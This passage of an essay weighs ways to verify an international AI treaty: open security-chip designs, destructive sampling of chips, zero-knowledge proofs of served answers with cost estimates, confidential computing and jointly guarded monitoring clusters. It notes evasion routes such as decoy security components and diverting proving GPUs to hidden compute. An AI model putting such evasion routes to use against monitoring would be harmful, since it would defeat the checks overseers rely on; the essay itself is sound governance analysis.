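States that don't trust a chip vendor might still trust a chip whose design is public. Gloria Z cites OpenTitan and Caliptra, two of several projects that publish open designs for security hardware, and notes that some of these designs are already used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Engineers from each state could search the designs for back doors, as they already do with open-source encryption software.

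But the engineers study only the design, and nobody outside the factory sees whether the chip matches it. Baker and colleagues add that an open security component could be a decoy that isn't connected to the parts of the chip that matter. The component is also only a small piece of the hardware, and the rest of the AI chip may remain secret.

The verifier can take apart a sample of chips to check for alterations. Technicians remove the layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometres across, and taking it apart destroys it. As with sampled answers, a sample of 300 would very probably include an altered chip if a state had altered 1 per cent of its chips, but not if it had altered one in 1,000. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, which seems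 affordable for a major treaty.

A microscope also can't show whether the factory kept a copy of a chip's secret key. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive the key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so the factory doesn't have to install one. Someone would still have to check that the factory hadn't read out the key before shipping the chip.

### The price of proving a large service

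Rivals who distrust every vendor might want zero-knowledge proofs of all declared answers.

Suppose a service handles a trillion tokens a day, counting prompts and answers, with a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Both numbers are assumptions, as are a price of $2 an hour for an H100 and a proving time that grows in proportion to the number of weights used. Let $r$ be the number of weights multiplied by the tokens that one GPU proves per second. Then

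$$\text{GPUs needed}=\frac{10^{12}\times10^{11}}{86{,}400\times r}.$$

FlashProve's reported speed gives an $r$ of $1.87\times10^{12}$. Attestable's highest claim is 77 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, which gives $2.39\times10^{12}$, the fastest reported rate after adjusting for model size. The oldest figure in the table, which Xia and colleagues still cite in November 2026, is 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. This figure assumes that each proof covers 2,048 tokens.

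| Basis of the estimate | Proving every token | Proving one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes for 13 billion weights | 39 million A100s | 3,900 A100s |
| FlashProve, measured by its developer | 619,000 H100s, $30 million a day | 62 H100s, $3,000 a day |
| Attestable, if its fastest claim holds | 485,000 H100s, $23 million a day | 49 H100s, $2,300 a day |

If Attestable's claim is true, the bill would be about a fifth lower, which wouldn't change the conclusion much. Proving every token would be extremely expensive even for the largest companies, but proving one in 10,000 would be a minor expense for many of them. These estimates are probably low for a real service, because texts longer than FlashProve can handle require more work per token. Special chips for making proofs might lower the cost, but of the 20 representative designs Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested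 on machine learning, all with image-recognition networks.

In practice, the verifier would choose whole answers rather than single tokens. If an answer and its prompt average 1,000 tokens, the service handles a billion answers a day, and checking one in 10,000 means checking 100,000 a day. If three in every 100,000 answers were false, the verifier would find at least one on 95 per cent of days. Finding none in a sample this size would therefore be strong evidence that the declared answers are mostly accurate.

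Proving everything could make coverage harder to establish, because the proofs would run on ordinary GPUs and somebody would have to check that all 619,000 of them were making proofs. If the operator diverted 1 per cent of the GPUs, the diverted ones could perform $10^{24}$ operations in less than two days at full speed.

### Commercial products or jointly inspected equipment

Gloria Z proposes building treaty verification on the confidential computing that companies already sell. Customers pay for privacy, so the technology improves without government orders. An auditor would check an attestation in almost the same way as a customer's phone does. A treaty could add its requirements to a system that already works, which is much easier than persuading very large companies to adopt cumbersome new procedures. Gloria Z thinks the technology's many security flaws can be fixed through years of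 testing and more open hardware.

The essay describes coverage as a problem with no settled solution and trust in the vendor's keys as the biggest open question. It also says that a company gains little from defending its product against a hostile state. That last difficulty seems to me the most serious, because commercial demand can fund protection against a curious administrator but may never fund protection against an intelligence agency.

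Baker and colleagues prefer to separate the monitoring equipment from the AI chips. AI chips have to be fast, and their makers are under pressure to release them quickly, often at the expense of security. A monitoring device can be slow and simple, which gives both sides a better chance of understanding it, and it could be added to chips already installed. For the analysis, they suggest small computing clusters that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and protects the machines, and the state under inspection controls what information leaves the cluster.

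Close monitoring with this equipment might require making and installing a device for every AI chip, or millions in total. Taps on the fastest links would require changes to proprietary hardware, and sensors outside a chip give only estimates of what happens inside it. Baker and colleagues expect that evading the technical layers will remain possible until research makes substantial progress.

The two plans also conflict, because confidential computing encrypts the traffic between chips and a network tap is of little use if the verifier can't decrypt what it records. The operator would have to either release the keys to a jointly guarded cluster or turn the encryption off during normal work, which would leave the weights less protected against theft.

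Extending commercial products looks like the better plan for a government that oversees its own companies and trusts the vendor, because the products already exist and mostly need wider coverage. The argument for jointly inspected equipment is stronger between hostile states, but nobody could install it quickly. An agreement reached in the next year or two would have to rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues count 529 listed contributors to Meta's Llama 3, any of whom might have reported a serious violation. They expect that number to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.
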